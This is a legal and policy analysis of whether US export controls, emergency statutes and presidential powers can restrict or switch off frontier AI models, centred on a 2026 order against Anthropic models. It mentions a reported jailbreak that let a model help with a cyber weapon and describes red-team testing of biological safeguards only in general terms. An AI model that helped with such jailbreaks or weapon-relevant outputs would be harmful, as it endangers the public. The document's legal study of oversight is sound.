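The government has not published its evidence. Its public case comes mainly from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, whose account appears in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks said that a credible partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused.

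Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, described a much smaller problem. The company wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

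Anthropic had a large commercial interest in this conclusion and ran the tests itself. But it also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were extremely strong. If that is right, the government probably overreacted, though officials may not have been able to know this on June 12, when they had one alarming report and a day to decide.

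What other models can do would also matter in a biological crisis. If three other chatbots give the same dangerous answer, switching off one model would achieve little, and the Commerce Department would have to send several letters at once.

### Eighteen days to restore access

On June 26, Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), allowed the model to be used by a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place until June 30, when Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. The public regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune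 (2026).

In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. It also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but refuses harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so.

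### Did export law allow it?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government control exports of commodities, software and technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item.

Lutnick cited two provisions. One, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, lets BIS send an "is informed" letter about specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using the provision to require a licence for every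 foreign person worldwide. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

His other provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), concerns emerging technologies essential to national security. It helps the government because it allows interim controls and gives notices to individual companies as an example. But it covers technologies that the government has already identified through an interagency process with public notice and comment. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), a June 18 letter from two House Democrats and two House Republicans, asks whether the department followed that process and, if not, what allowed the department to skip it.

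Even if either provision applied, the government would have to show that using a hosted model involves an export. Sending an item abroad is an export, and so is releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which is called a deemed export. But when a programmer in Toronto sends a prompt to Fable 5, the model weights stay on the provider's servers and only the answer crosses the border.

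BIS's past guidance favours the company. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau concluded that letting foreigners use software over the cloud is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that these opinions are still on the bureau's website. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology does not count as a release, because the technology has not yet been revealed. Someone who chats with Fable 5 never sees its weights, architecture or source code.

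The government could argue that access to a hosted model amounts to a slow release of the technology because of distillation, a technique in which a rival sends a model an enormous number of questions and uses the answers to train a copy. With enough answers, the copy might reproduce much of the model. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, to the human-readable source code, yet the EAR excludes object code from the deemed-export rule. If sharing object code does not count as a release despite the possibility of laborious reverse engineering, it is hard to see why access to a chatbot should count as one because of distillation.

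Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, is more sympathetic to the government and calls its legal framework plausible. He considers the weights, the outputs and access to the running model separately. The weights are the easiest to treat as technology, but controlling them would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees, since users never receive them. Outputs might count as technology when they contain information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. The government would then have to justify a ban on all foreign access as a preventive measure, on the grounds that the company's filters are too weak to stop the controlled outputs. The legal question would therefore depend on the disputed jailbreak.

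The Harvard Law Review essay finds that this output theory does not fit the June letter. Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular outputs or any controlled items they would help someone make. Outputs that nobody has requested yet also look much like the potential access that BIS had said was not a release.

The two analyses agree more than their conclusions suggest. Rozenshtein also thinks it is far from clear that remote use is an export, and his best argument for the government is one that Lutnick did not make. The June order, as Lutnick wrote it, probably exceeded the department's authority. A letter based on specific dangerous outputs would be more likely to fall within that authority, which is important for biology.

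### Why no court decided the question

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in Washington on June 23. Legion is a California company that makes software for lawyers, and its developers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that Legion asked the judge to set the order aside and planned to seek a preliminary order blocking enforcement. Legion argued that no statute gave the department this power, and that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide so large a question. The second argument relies on the same doctrine that had helped defeat the federal eviction ban.

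Legion dropped *Legion LegalTech v. United States* after access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). The court therefore did not rule on whether the order was lawful.

The lawsuit would have been harder to win than the weakness of the government's theory suggests. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, including the provisions that let people challenge an agency's action as unlawful or arbitrary. A challenger can still raise constitutional claims or argue that the agency plainly exceeded its powers, but the test for the second argument is demanding. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a federal appeals court in Washington applied that test to a Chinese textile company on a Commerce Department blacklist and refused to order its removal while the case continued.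 Legion's judge would have had to follow that precedent. BIS's opinions on cloud software, which contradict the government's theory, would have helped Legion, but a doubtful order could still have stayed in force for the first few weeks, and the government may not need it for longer than that in a biological crisis.

A House hearing in July, covered by S&P Global (2026), did not settle the matter either. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, confirmed that the order had gone through no interagency review. He said none was required, because the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but do not have to approve "is informed" letters. When a member asked whether BIS had analysed the model itself, he said that was CAISI's job. Kessler expected more rules on advanced models and mentioned the president's June executive order, which set up a voluntary system for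 showing models to the government before release. He added that companies that ignored the system now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal".

On August 3, five senators wrote to Lutnick and other senior officials. They asked what standard a model must meet before the government restricts it, which laws the government would use and how a company could seek reconsideration. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days. Neither they nor the House members who wrote in June appear to have received a public reply.

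### The missing law on remote access

The Remote Access Security Act would remove part of the doubt by extending export controls to remote access by foreign persons, including access through the internet. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, and sent it to the Senate, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. It had still not become law by mid-November, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS had lobbied for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power. A court would not treat an unfinished bill as proof that existing law is too weak, but if BIS relied on existing law, it would have to explain why it had asked for a power it claimed to have already.

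BIS went further in November 2026, without waiting for Congress, by issuing a rule on remote access to advanced chips. The rule requires exporters to get a licence to supply data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. It concerns chips and servers, so it would not cover someone abroad asking a chatbot about a virus. It shows that the bureau now takes a wider view of its power over cloud services, although WilmerHale questions whether the statute supports all of it.

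The same rule removed model weights from the list of controlled technologies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Biden administration had added them in January 2025, and the Trump administration had declined to enforce the entry. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead use 0Y521, a temporary category for items not yet listed, once it has identified which technical features make a model dangerous. BIS could identify those features before a crisis.

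### Would the rules on biological weapons fit better?

"Is informed" letters have long been connected with weapons of mass destruction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department has regularly used them to stop chip exports to particular Chinese companies that might be involved in weapons work. Case A is closer to this purpose than the June episode was, and it would let BIS rely on different rules.

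| Provision | When it applies | Main difficulty in Case A |
|---|---|---|
| § 744.22 (cited in June) | An item may reach military-intelligence services in certain countries | A terrorist or lone attacker does not work for one |
| § 4817(b)(1) (cited in June) | The government has identified an emerging technology through the required process | The process is too slow unless officials finish it before the crisis |
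| Controls on listed pathogens and toxins | Someone exports non-public information needed to produce them | Exports to many allied countries need no licence, and a new pathogen may not be on the list |
| § 744.4 | An exporter knows, or BIS warns, that an item may go to chemical or biological weapons work | There must be an export |
| § 744.6 | A US person provides a service that he or she knows may assist such work | There must be a link to a weapons project |

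Section 744.4 requires a licence to export an item if the exporter knows it will be used to design, make or use chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and a company cannot escape the requirement by deliberately avoiding the facts. BIS can also impose the requirement by notice when it finds an unacceptable risk of such use. It may give the notice by telephone and confirm it in writing within two working days, which is fast enough for Case A.

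The rule still requires an export, but the output theory works much better here than it did in June. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains that the EAR already control proprietary information on producing dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as Nipah virus and ricin. If the model gives someone abroad a workable method for producing one, the answer may be controlled technology that the company has exported in writing. Officials could then point to an actual release and to a controlled item that the information helps to make.

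The company would reply that the answer only repeats published science, which the EAR generally exclude. Bloomfield and colleagues think a model can combine public facts into something new enough to fall under the controls, but nobody has tested this in court. Deciding whether a particular answer qualifies would also require a rapid scientific judgment.

The order's breadth would also be a problem. Section 744.4 lets BIS require a licence for a specific export, or for exports of specified items to a certain end user. A letter naming the foreign accounts that have used the jailbreak would fit this wording well, but one covering every foreigner would stretch it, as Lutnick's letter did with the similar wording of § 744.22. The government could argue that the jailbreak is spreading too quickly for it to name the users. That argument is better than the one it had in June, but it would weaken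 each day as investigators identified users from the logs.

Section 744.6 applies whether or not using a hosted model counts as an export, because it regulates the activities of US persons, including American companies. It forbids them to provide a service without a licence if they know that it "may assist or benefit" the design, development or production of biological weapons. A hosted model is a service, so nobody has to decide whether a prompt and its reply release technology. The Export Control Reform Act also gives the rule a clear basis, because it requires the president to control the activities of US persons relating to biological weapons.

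In October 2022, BIS announced that under § 744.6 US persons needed licences to support certain advanced chip production in China, and American equipment makers soon withdrew staff from Chinese factories. BIS has not used the rule in a comparable way against an AI company. Even so, § 744.6 is the best basis in the table for a quick order in Case A, provided that BIS can connect the service to someone's weapons work.

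### The American user at home

The deemed-export rule does not apply when an American in the United States gets an answer from an American company. Section 744.4 does not apply either, because the domestic transfers it mentions are those within a foreign country. In June, Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. A company that had verified its customers' nationality could have obeyed the order and kept serving every American, including one trying to make a weapon. An attacker abroad could also try to pass as American.

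Section 744.6 closes part of this gap. Bloomfield and colleagues read it as covering support for biological weapons work inside the United States as well as abroad. If the FBI identifies an American suspect and shows the provider his conversations, the provider would need a licence to keep serving him, which BIS would refuse. Criminal law on material support already gives the provider a strong reason to close his account, but § 744.6 sets a standard that is easier to meet ("may assist") and lets BIS act by letter, without first going to a judge.

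Most of the danger in Case A comes from unidentified people. To shut the model off for them, BIS would have to tell the company that serving any American might support a weapons project while the jailbreak still worked. The rule's text gives this some support, because BIS may require a licence when an activity "could involve" prohibited assistance. But almost all of the model's users would be doing ordinary things like writing essays or fixing software. That reading would turn a foreign-trade law into a domestic licensing system for American software, and a court would probably want much clearer permission from Congress. The company could also object on free-speech grounds.

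A narrower order would have a better chance. BIS could require a licence to provide the model only while a particular jailbreak remains open, and let the company resume normal service once it has blocked the dangerous questions. In June, Anthropic took more than two weeks to train its new classifier, work with the government and restore public access. In an emergency, a company could probably start with a crude filter that refused nearly all advanced biology questions, and improve it later. Students and scientists would lose useful answers for a while, but everyone else could keep using the model.

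### How the same rules slow biological safety testing

An export order can also exclude people needed to repair the model. Rozenshtein made this point about Anthropic's foreign researchers. Lutnick did not exempt those researchers for Mythos 5 until two weeks after his first letter. In biology the problem exists even without an emergency order, because many leading biosecurity experts are foreign nationals.

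Before releasing a model, developers ask specialists to find out how much it would help someone make a biological weapon. The specialists write difficult questions, try to defeat the safeguards and record the model's answers. All of this material may contain controlled information. If an American tester in Washington sends controlled results to a British colleague in Palo Alto, the law treats that as an export to Britain, even though the file never leaves the United States. Fixing the problems that testing reveals may require further sharing, which would raise the same issue.

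According to Bloomfield and colleagues, a licence can take a month or more, while competition pushes companies to finish testing within weeks. A company can delay its release, leave out foreign experts or risk breaking the law. Bloomfield and colleagues do not count how many tests have been affected, so the size of the problem is unclear. However, OpenAI complained to the White House in October 2025 that export controls were an obstacle to safety testing, and asked for general permission to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

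The EAR let companies share certain biological technology without a licence with people from the Australia Group, whose 43 members cooperate against the spread of chemical and biological weapons. BIS can also approve repeated sharing with named people over several years. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which govern military technology, are stricter. They apply to biological agents specifically designed or modified for military purposes, and require approval for almost any sharing of related technical data with foreigners. Their exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia do not cover information about such agents.

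Section 744.6 also creates a risk for American testers. A researcher who gets a model to describe part of a weapons project might worry that this counts as assisting one. Bloomfield and colleagues believe that good-faith testing is plainly different from making a weapon, but they want BIS to confirm it. They also propose faster licence decisions and an exception for approved testing organisations that screen their staff and keep records. They would keep the controls, because a company that may be liable for the information foreigners get from its model has a good reason to test it carefully.

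Officials and companies could arrange much of this before a crisis. With multi-year approvals already in place, foreign experts could start checking a repaired model on the first day, as long as the emergency letter exempted them.

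## Can the president use other emergency statutes, or act without one?

Export controls do little about an American who asks an American company's model for help with a pathogen. None of the president's other emergency powers clearly allows a takedown for users inside the United States, although some sound broad enough to. The strongest, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), depends on a foreign connection. The others mainly let the government buy things, collect information or shut down physical equipment. A president who acted without any statute would have a good case for stopping an attacker, but a much weaker one for giving orders to a company that has broken no law.

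LawAI ranked eleven groups of existing powers by how useful they might be for overseeing advanced AI. It put the Defense Production Act, export controls and IEEPA at the top, but concluded that existing powers could not support a complete oversight system. An emergency order against one model is narrower, so existing powers might support it even though they would not support a licensing system. LawAI wrote before the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on IEEPA, which makes it harder to apply old statutes to new purposes.

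### How a declaration unlocks other powers

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets the procedure for most emergency declarations. A declaration lets the president use emergency powers that Congress has placed in other statutes. There are more than a hundred of these powers, but the act itself doesn't let him command anyone. The president signs a proclamation or executive order, names the statutes he intends to use, notifies Congress and publishes the declaration. He can sign within an hour of hearing about a threat, without prior approval. The act does not define a national emergency, and judges rarely question a president's finding that one exists.

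It is much harder to end an emergency than to declare one. The 1976 act originally let Congress end one by a vote that the president could not veto. After the Supreme Court ruled such votes unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress amended the act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Both houses voted twice in 2019 to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed both resolutions, and his opponents lacked the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but the president can do that by issuing a brief notice. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later. A restriction on an AI model meant to last a few days could therefore last for years unless the order set an end date.

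The president may not need a new declaration. In 1994 President Clinton declared a national emergency over the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and his successors have repeatedly renewed it. The president could use that emergency to issue a quick order against foreigners trying to make a biological weapon.

The four statutes most relevant to Cases A and B have different triggers, and two of them do not require an emergency declaration.

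| Statute | Trigger | Power | What it reaches | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | Emergency declaration over a threat that comes largely from abroad | Block or prohibit transactions | Dealings in which a foreigner has an interest | Domestic users, and an exemption for informational materials |
| Defense Production Act | A need connected with "national defense", broadly defined | Put government orders first, allocate resources, demand information | American businesses | It exists to increase or share out supply |
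| 47 U.S.C. § 606(c), on radio | Proclamation of war, public peril or another national emergency | Close or take over equipment | Radio stations and devices useful for navigation | A data centre is neither |
| 47 U.S.C. § 606(d), on wire | Proclamation of war or a threat of war | Close or take over facilities | Facilities for wire communication | It needs a threat of war |
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Written finding that a supplier creates a risk of sabotage | Exclude the supplier | Purchases for sensitive military systems | The public can still use the model |

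### IEEPA and the foreign connection

To use IEEPA, the president must declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. He can then investigate, block or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. An order can take effect as soon as he signs it, and a wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison.

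Sanctions would work well in Case A against known foreign users. The Treasury Department could put a group seeking a virus on its sanctions list, and the AI company would then have to close any account it could link to the group. The government would also avoid the argument over whether using a hosted model counts as an export. American sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services, according to the Harvard Law Review. But the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter, so barring one company from serving any foreigner would probably require a presidential order.

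When an American pays an American company for an answer, there is normally no foreign interest. A court would be very unlikely to accept the argument that the company's foreign investors supply one, even though sanctions rules define an interest in property very broadly. Nearly every large American company has foreign shareholders, so this argument would let the president control most of the economy by declaring an emergency. An American organisation also keeps its constitutional rights even when it has a genuine foreign link. In 2012 a federal appeals court held that the Treasury should have obtained a warrant before freezing the assets of an Oregon charity that it had linked to al-Qaeda.

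IEEPA also contains an exemption that may well cover AI models. The Berman Amendment, which Congress passed in 1988 and expanded in 1994, stops the president from using the act to regulate, directly or indirectly, the import or export of "informational materials". Its examples include publications, films, photographs and CD-ROMs, and it applies regardless of format. A separate exemption protects personal communications that transfer nothing of value.

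Courts have already relied on the exemptions to block an attempt to shut down a digital service. In 2020 President Trump tried to use IEEPA to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. The government argued that it was regulating business transactions, not the videos themselves. Two federal judges blocked the restrictions, largely because they would have indirectly stopped Americans from exchanging informational materials with people abroad. Congress later passed a separate law aimed at TikTok.

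An AI company could make a similar argument, and the customer that sued over the June 2026 export order made it in its complaint. The government's best reply is that a chatbot writes its answer only after the user asks, whereas the Treasury's rules protect materials that already exist when the transaction takes place. That reply would not work in Case B, because published model weights already exist. There, the government would have to argue that weights are a working tool, because they control what a computer does and no human can read them. LawAI considers it unsettled whether the exemptions cover weights sent abroad.

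The Berman Amendment also has an exception for exports that the government controls to prevent the spread of weapons or terrorism. Detailed instructions for producing a listed pathogen could fall within it. But the exception refers to an export law that Congress mostly replaced in 2018, so it is unclear what the exception now covers.

Executive Order 13873, which President Trump issued under IEEPA in 2019, lets the Commerce Department prohibit Americans from acquiring or using technology from foreign adversaries when it creates an unacceptable risk. The department used this power in 2024 to ban antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. According to the Harvard Law Review, the order is a poor fit for the American models in the June episode because it concerns imports and requires officials to identify a foreign adversary.

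It would fit Case B much better if a Chinese company had published the dangerous weights. Commerce could then try to stop American websites from hosting them and American businesses from using them. The department normally gives the affected company 30 days to respond to a proposed ban, and anyone could download the model in the meantime. The company or an American user could also rely on the Berman Amendment. The ban would not affect copies abroad.

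### What the tariff ruling changed

In February 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, by six votes to three, that IEEPA's power to "regulate … importation" did not include a power to impose tariffs. President Trump had used the act to impose them, citing drug trafficking and trade deficits, and the government had collected more than $200 billion from importers, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

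The six justices disagreed about whether to rely on the major questions doctrine, the rule from the federal eviction case that officials need clear permission from Congress to use a power of great economic or political significance. Chief Justice Roberts, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, based part of his reasoning on it. Judges are especially doubtful when officials claim a large power under an old statute that nobody has used that way. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court used the doctrine to reject a plan to shift the country's electricity generation away from coal.

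The administration argued that the major questions doctrine should not apply to emergencies or foreign affairs. Roberts rejected both arguments and wrote, "There is no exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency statutes" (quoted in Reason, 2026). According to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026), he also suggested that courts should be sceptical when a president relies on an alleged emergency to take over a power that belongs to Congress. Justices Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson reached the same result from the text of IEEPA without using the doctrine.

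The doctrine's strength is now disputed because only three justices relied on it, and The Regulatory Review says it appears more tenuous. This helps the government little, because to win a similar case, the government would probably need to persuade either some of the justices who want clear permission for a major power or some of those who held the government to the statute's ordinary meaning.

An order barring foreigners from using a dangerous model would be easier to defend than the tariffs were. IEEPA expressly allows the president to "prevent or prohibit" transactions, and presidents have used it for decades to cut foreigners off from American services. The tariff ruling is a much greater problem for an order that shuts the model off for Americans, because the government would have to read IEEPA's language about foreign interests in an unusual way to claim power over domestic software.

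As with a takedown under public-health law, the government could argue that a brief order against one model raises no major question. The company might reply that millions of people and thousands of businesses use the model, and that the same legal theory would cover every other model in the country. Even if the government won that argument, the order would still require a foreign interest, however brief it was.

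### Making companies produce, report and cooperate

The Defense Production Act more plausibly applies to domestic companies. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War, and has repeatedly widened its definition of "national defense". According to LawAI, official guidance allows the government to use the act's main powers against terrorism, cyberattacks and pandemics.

The act's best-known power, the priorities power, lets officials require a company to fill a government order before its other orders. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used it to obtain masks, ventilators and materials for vaccines. It could help a great deal in the same way in Case B, where nobody can recall the weights. Officials could also use it to give scientists studying a new pathogen priority access to cloud computing.

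The priorities power could probably also help with a repair in Case A. If an AI company sold custom safety tools, the government might order a filter for dangerous biology questions and require the company to build it before filling other orders. But ordering the filter does not force the company to install it in the service it offers everyone else.

The government might try to take down a dangerous model through the act's allocations power, which covers "materials, services, and facilities". For example, it could allocate a data centre's computing power to vaccine research and leave none for the model. LawAI describes a related idea, in which officials order companies that do not meet safety requirements to work on something else first. It calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the act and notes that no administration has used the allocations power since the end of the Cold War.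 The act also forbids officials from controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless it is scarce and essential to national defence. A company would argue that the government was rationing computing power as a pretext for banning a product.

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the act in almost the opposite way, to make the company provide its models without certain restrictions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). He did not carry out the threat, so no court decided whether the act allowed this. Compelling a company to supply the military is closer to the law's usual purpose than compelling it to stop serving the public.

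Section 705 of the act is more useful for finding out what has happened, because it lets the government demand information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". In 2023 President Biden relied on the act to require developers of powerful models to report their safety tests and who possessed their weights. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, which did not change the statute. In Case A, officials could use § 705 to demand the biological test results that the company was reluctant to share. Critics of the Biden order argued that the act is about production and cannot support restrictions on AI. LawAI finds this unconvincing as an objection to reporting requirements, though it acknowledges that the government has mostly used § 705 for one-off industry surveys. The objection would be much stronger against a takedown than against a reporting requirement.

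These powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026, and it is unclear whether they are still in force. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) shows that the administration was still directing money under the act three weeks later. This does not prove that Congress had renewed the act, because the government can sometimes spend money it already has after a programme's other powers lapse. Officials would need to establish whether the powers are in force before sending a company a compulsory order.

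One useful part of the act, § 708, does not depend on renewal. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between competing companies, and approval gives those companies a defence against antitrust claims. AI developers could use such an agreement to tell one another about a jailbreak immediately and block it on all their services. DNA suppliers could use one to share the names of suspicious customers.

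But they would have to prepare the agreement in advance. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that the president authorized such agreements among weapons makers in June 2026, and that a Pentagon official had been working on the idea since around the previous September. Weapons makers needed months even with a common interest in selling weapons, so competing AI developers would be unlikely to negotiate an agreement on the first morning of a crisis.

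### The Communications Act and the data centre

Section 706 of the Communications Act (47 U.S.C. § 606) looks like a more direct way to switch something off. Once the president proclaims a national emergency, its radio provision lets him close or take over radio stations and any device that emits electromagnetic radiation within a certain range of frequencies and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles".

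LawAI considers an argument that the provision covers servers and data centres because almost every computer emits some electromagnetic radiation. It doubts that a court would agree and calls any such use completely unprecedented. The argument is particularly weak because the provision refers to navigation. Congress was worried about enemy aircraft navigating by radio signals, and aircraft do not use stray radiation from servers to navigate.

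The wire provision is closer to modern data networks. It lets the president close "any facility or station for wire communication", and the Communications Act defines wire communication to include equipment and services that support the transmission. The government could argue that data centres are covered because they send their answers over cables, although the company would say that its servers produce the messages that the network carries.

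But the president can use the wire provision only after proclaiming that there is a war or a threat of war involving the United States; a national emergency alone is not enough. The proclamation might be credible if a foreign government were using the model to prepare a biological attack. A jailbreak used by unknown people, or a plot by one American, would be a very doubtful basis for it. The power is also crude, since closing a data centre could cut off hospitals and banks that rent servers in the same building. In Case B it would be almost useless, because the president would have to close much of the internet to stop people from copying one file.

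### Blacklisting a supplier

The government can also stop buying from a company. Under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, the defense secretary can exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The secretary must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and explain the decision to Congress.

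In Case A, Hegseth could use this power to keep a compromised model out of a weapons system. This would not reduce the biological danger, because the power does not let him stop the public, or even defence contractors doing unrelated work, from using the model.

The government tested these limits after the Pentagon demanded access to Anthropic's models for "all lawful uses" and Anthropic refused to let them be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Defense Secretary Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and on March 3 he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713.

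Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got different results. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the § 3252 designation was unlawful. She found that the law was meant for hidden sabotage, and that openly disagreeing about a contract did not make Anthropic an adversary. She also found that Hegseth had not shown that he properly considered less intrusive measures. The government conceded that no statute supported his ban on all business between contractors and Anthropic. Judge Lin also ruled that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech and had not given it a fair chance to respond beforehand.

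A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the § 4713 designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this statute refers to the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, while § 3252 refers to an adversary. The majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude within the meaning of the law by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motives did not matter. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor must now agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

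Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, and the administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The § 4713 designation remains in force, and Judge Lin's injunction blocks the other designation.

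The appeals court's reading could discourage a company from making its model safer. In 2025 the CDC was using a commercial version of Claude that refused some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A company that rushed to add a biology filter in response to Case A might block government scientists in the same way. If the military depended on the model for biological defence, officials could call the filter a supply-chain risk. An emergency order should therefore protect companies from punishment for restrictions the government requested.

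The two courts also differed on how much warning the government owed Anthropic. Judge Lin accepted that an urgent threat can justify acting first and hearing the company afterwards, but found no evidence of urgency. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court accepted the government's claim of urgency, partly because the Iran war began within days of the dispute. In a biological crisis, the government could probably act before a hearing if it had specific evidence of imminent harm. Officials should record that evidence at the time, because Judge Lin was particularly critical of justifications that appeared after the decision.

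### Acting without a statute

Before claiming a power of his own, the president could consider whether consumer protection law is enough. LawAI's survey includes the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against practices likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, unless the benefits outweigh the injury. The commission can act without a foreign connection and can ask a judge for a quick injunction. But it has mostly dealt with problems such as fraud and careless handling of personal data, and has little experience with weapons. It would have to persuade a judge that keeping a jailbroken model online was an unfair business practice, which is possible but untested.

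The leading case on whether the president can act without sufficient statutory authority is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered the government to take over most of the nation's steel mills to prevent a strike. He argued that the army needed steel and that his constitutional powers as president and commander in chief allowed the seizure. The Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3 because neither the Constitution nor an act of Congress gave him that power.

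Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become the usual test. It divides presidential actions into three categories:

1. **Congress has authorized the action.** The president's power is at its greatest, since he has both his own authority and whatever Congress can give him.
2. **Congress has been silent.** Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the result may depend on the circumstances more than on abstract legal theory.
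3. **Congress has opposed the action, expressly or by implication.** Power is at its "lowest ebb", and the president can win only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot take away.

An order under IEEPA to close a foreign terrorist's account would belong in the first category. The government would place a general takedown in the second, because no statute forbids the president to switch off a dangerous AI model. The company would argue for the third, since Congress exempted informational materials from IEEPA and allowed controls on the civilian market only in cases of scarcity. In *Youngstown*, Congress had considered and rejected a presidential power to seize factories in labour disputes, and this counted against Truman. Congress has not refused the president power over AI as clearly. A court could reasonably choose the second or third category, but the government's legal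 position would be insecure in either.

The president has more freedom when he manages the government's own affairs. Judge Lin rejected Anthropic's claim, based on *Youngstown*, that the president had no power to tell federal agencies to stop using its products. She found that Anthropic had not shown that he clearly exceeded his constitutional authority, although she ruled for the company on other grounds. This part of her decision offers little support for a takedown, which would interfere with private customers.

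The case for acting without Congress is strongest when an attack is imminent. Suppose federal agents learn that a group will release a virus tonight and is using a hosted model to solve its last technical problem, and they cannot reach the company or a judge in time. The president could argue that the Constitution lets him repel a sudden attack. In the *Prize Cases* (1863), the Supreme Court upheld President Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports, which he had ordered before Congress approved it, and said that a president must meet an attack without waiting for legislation.

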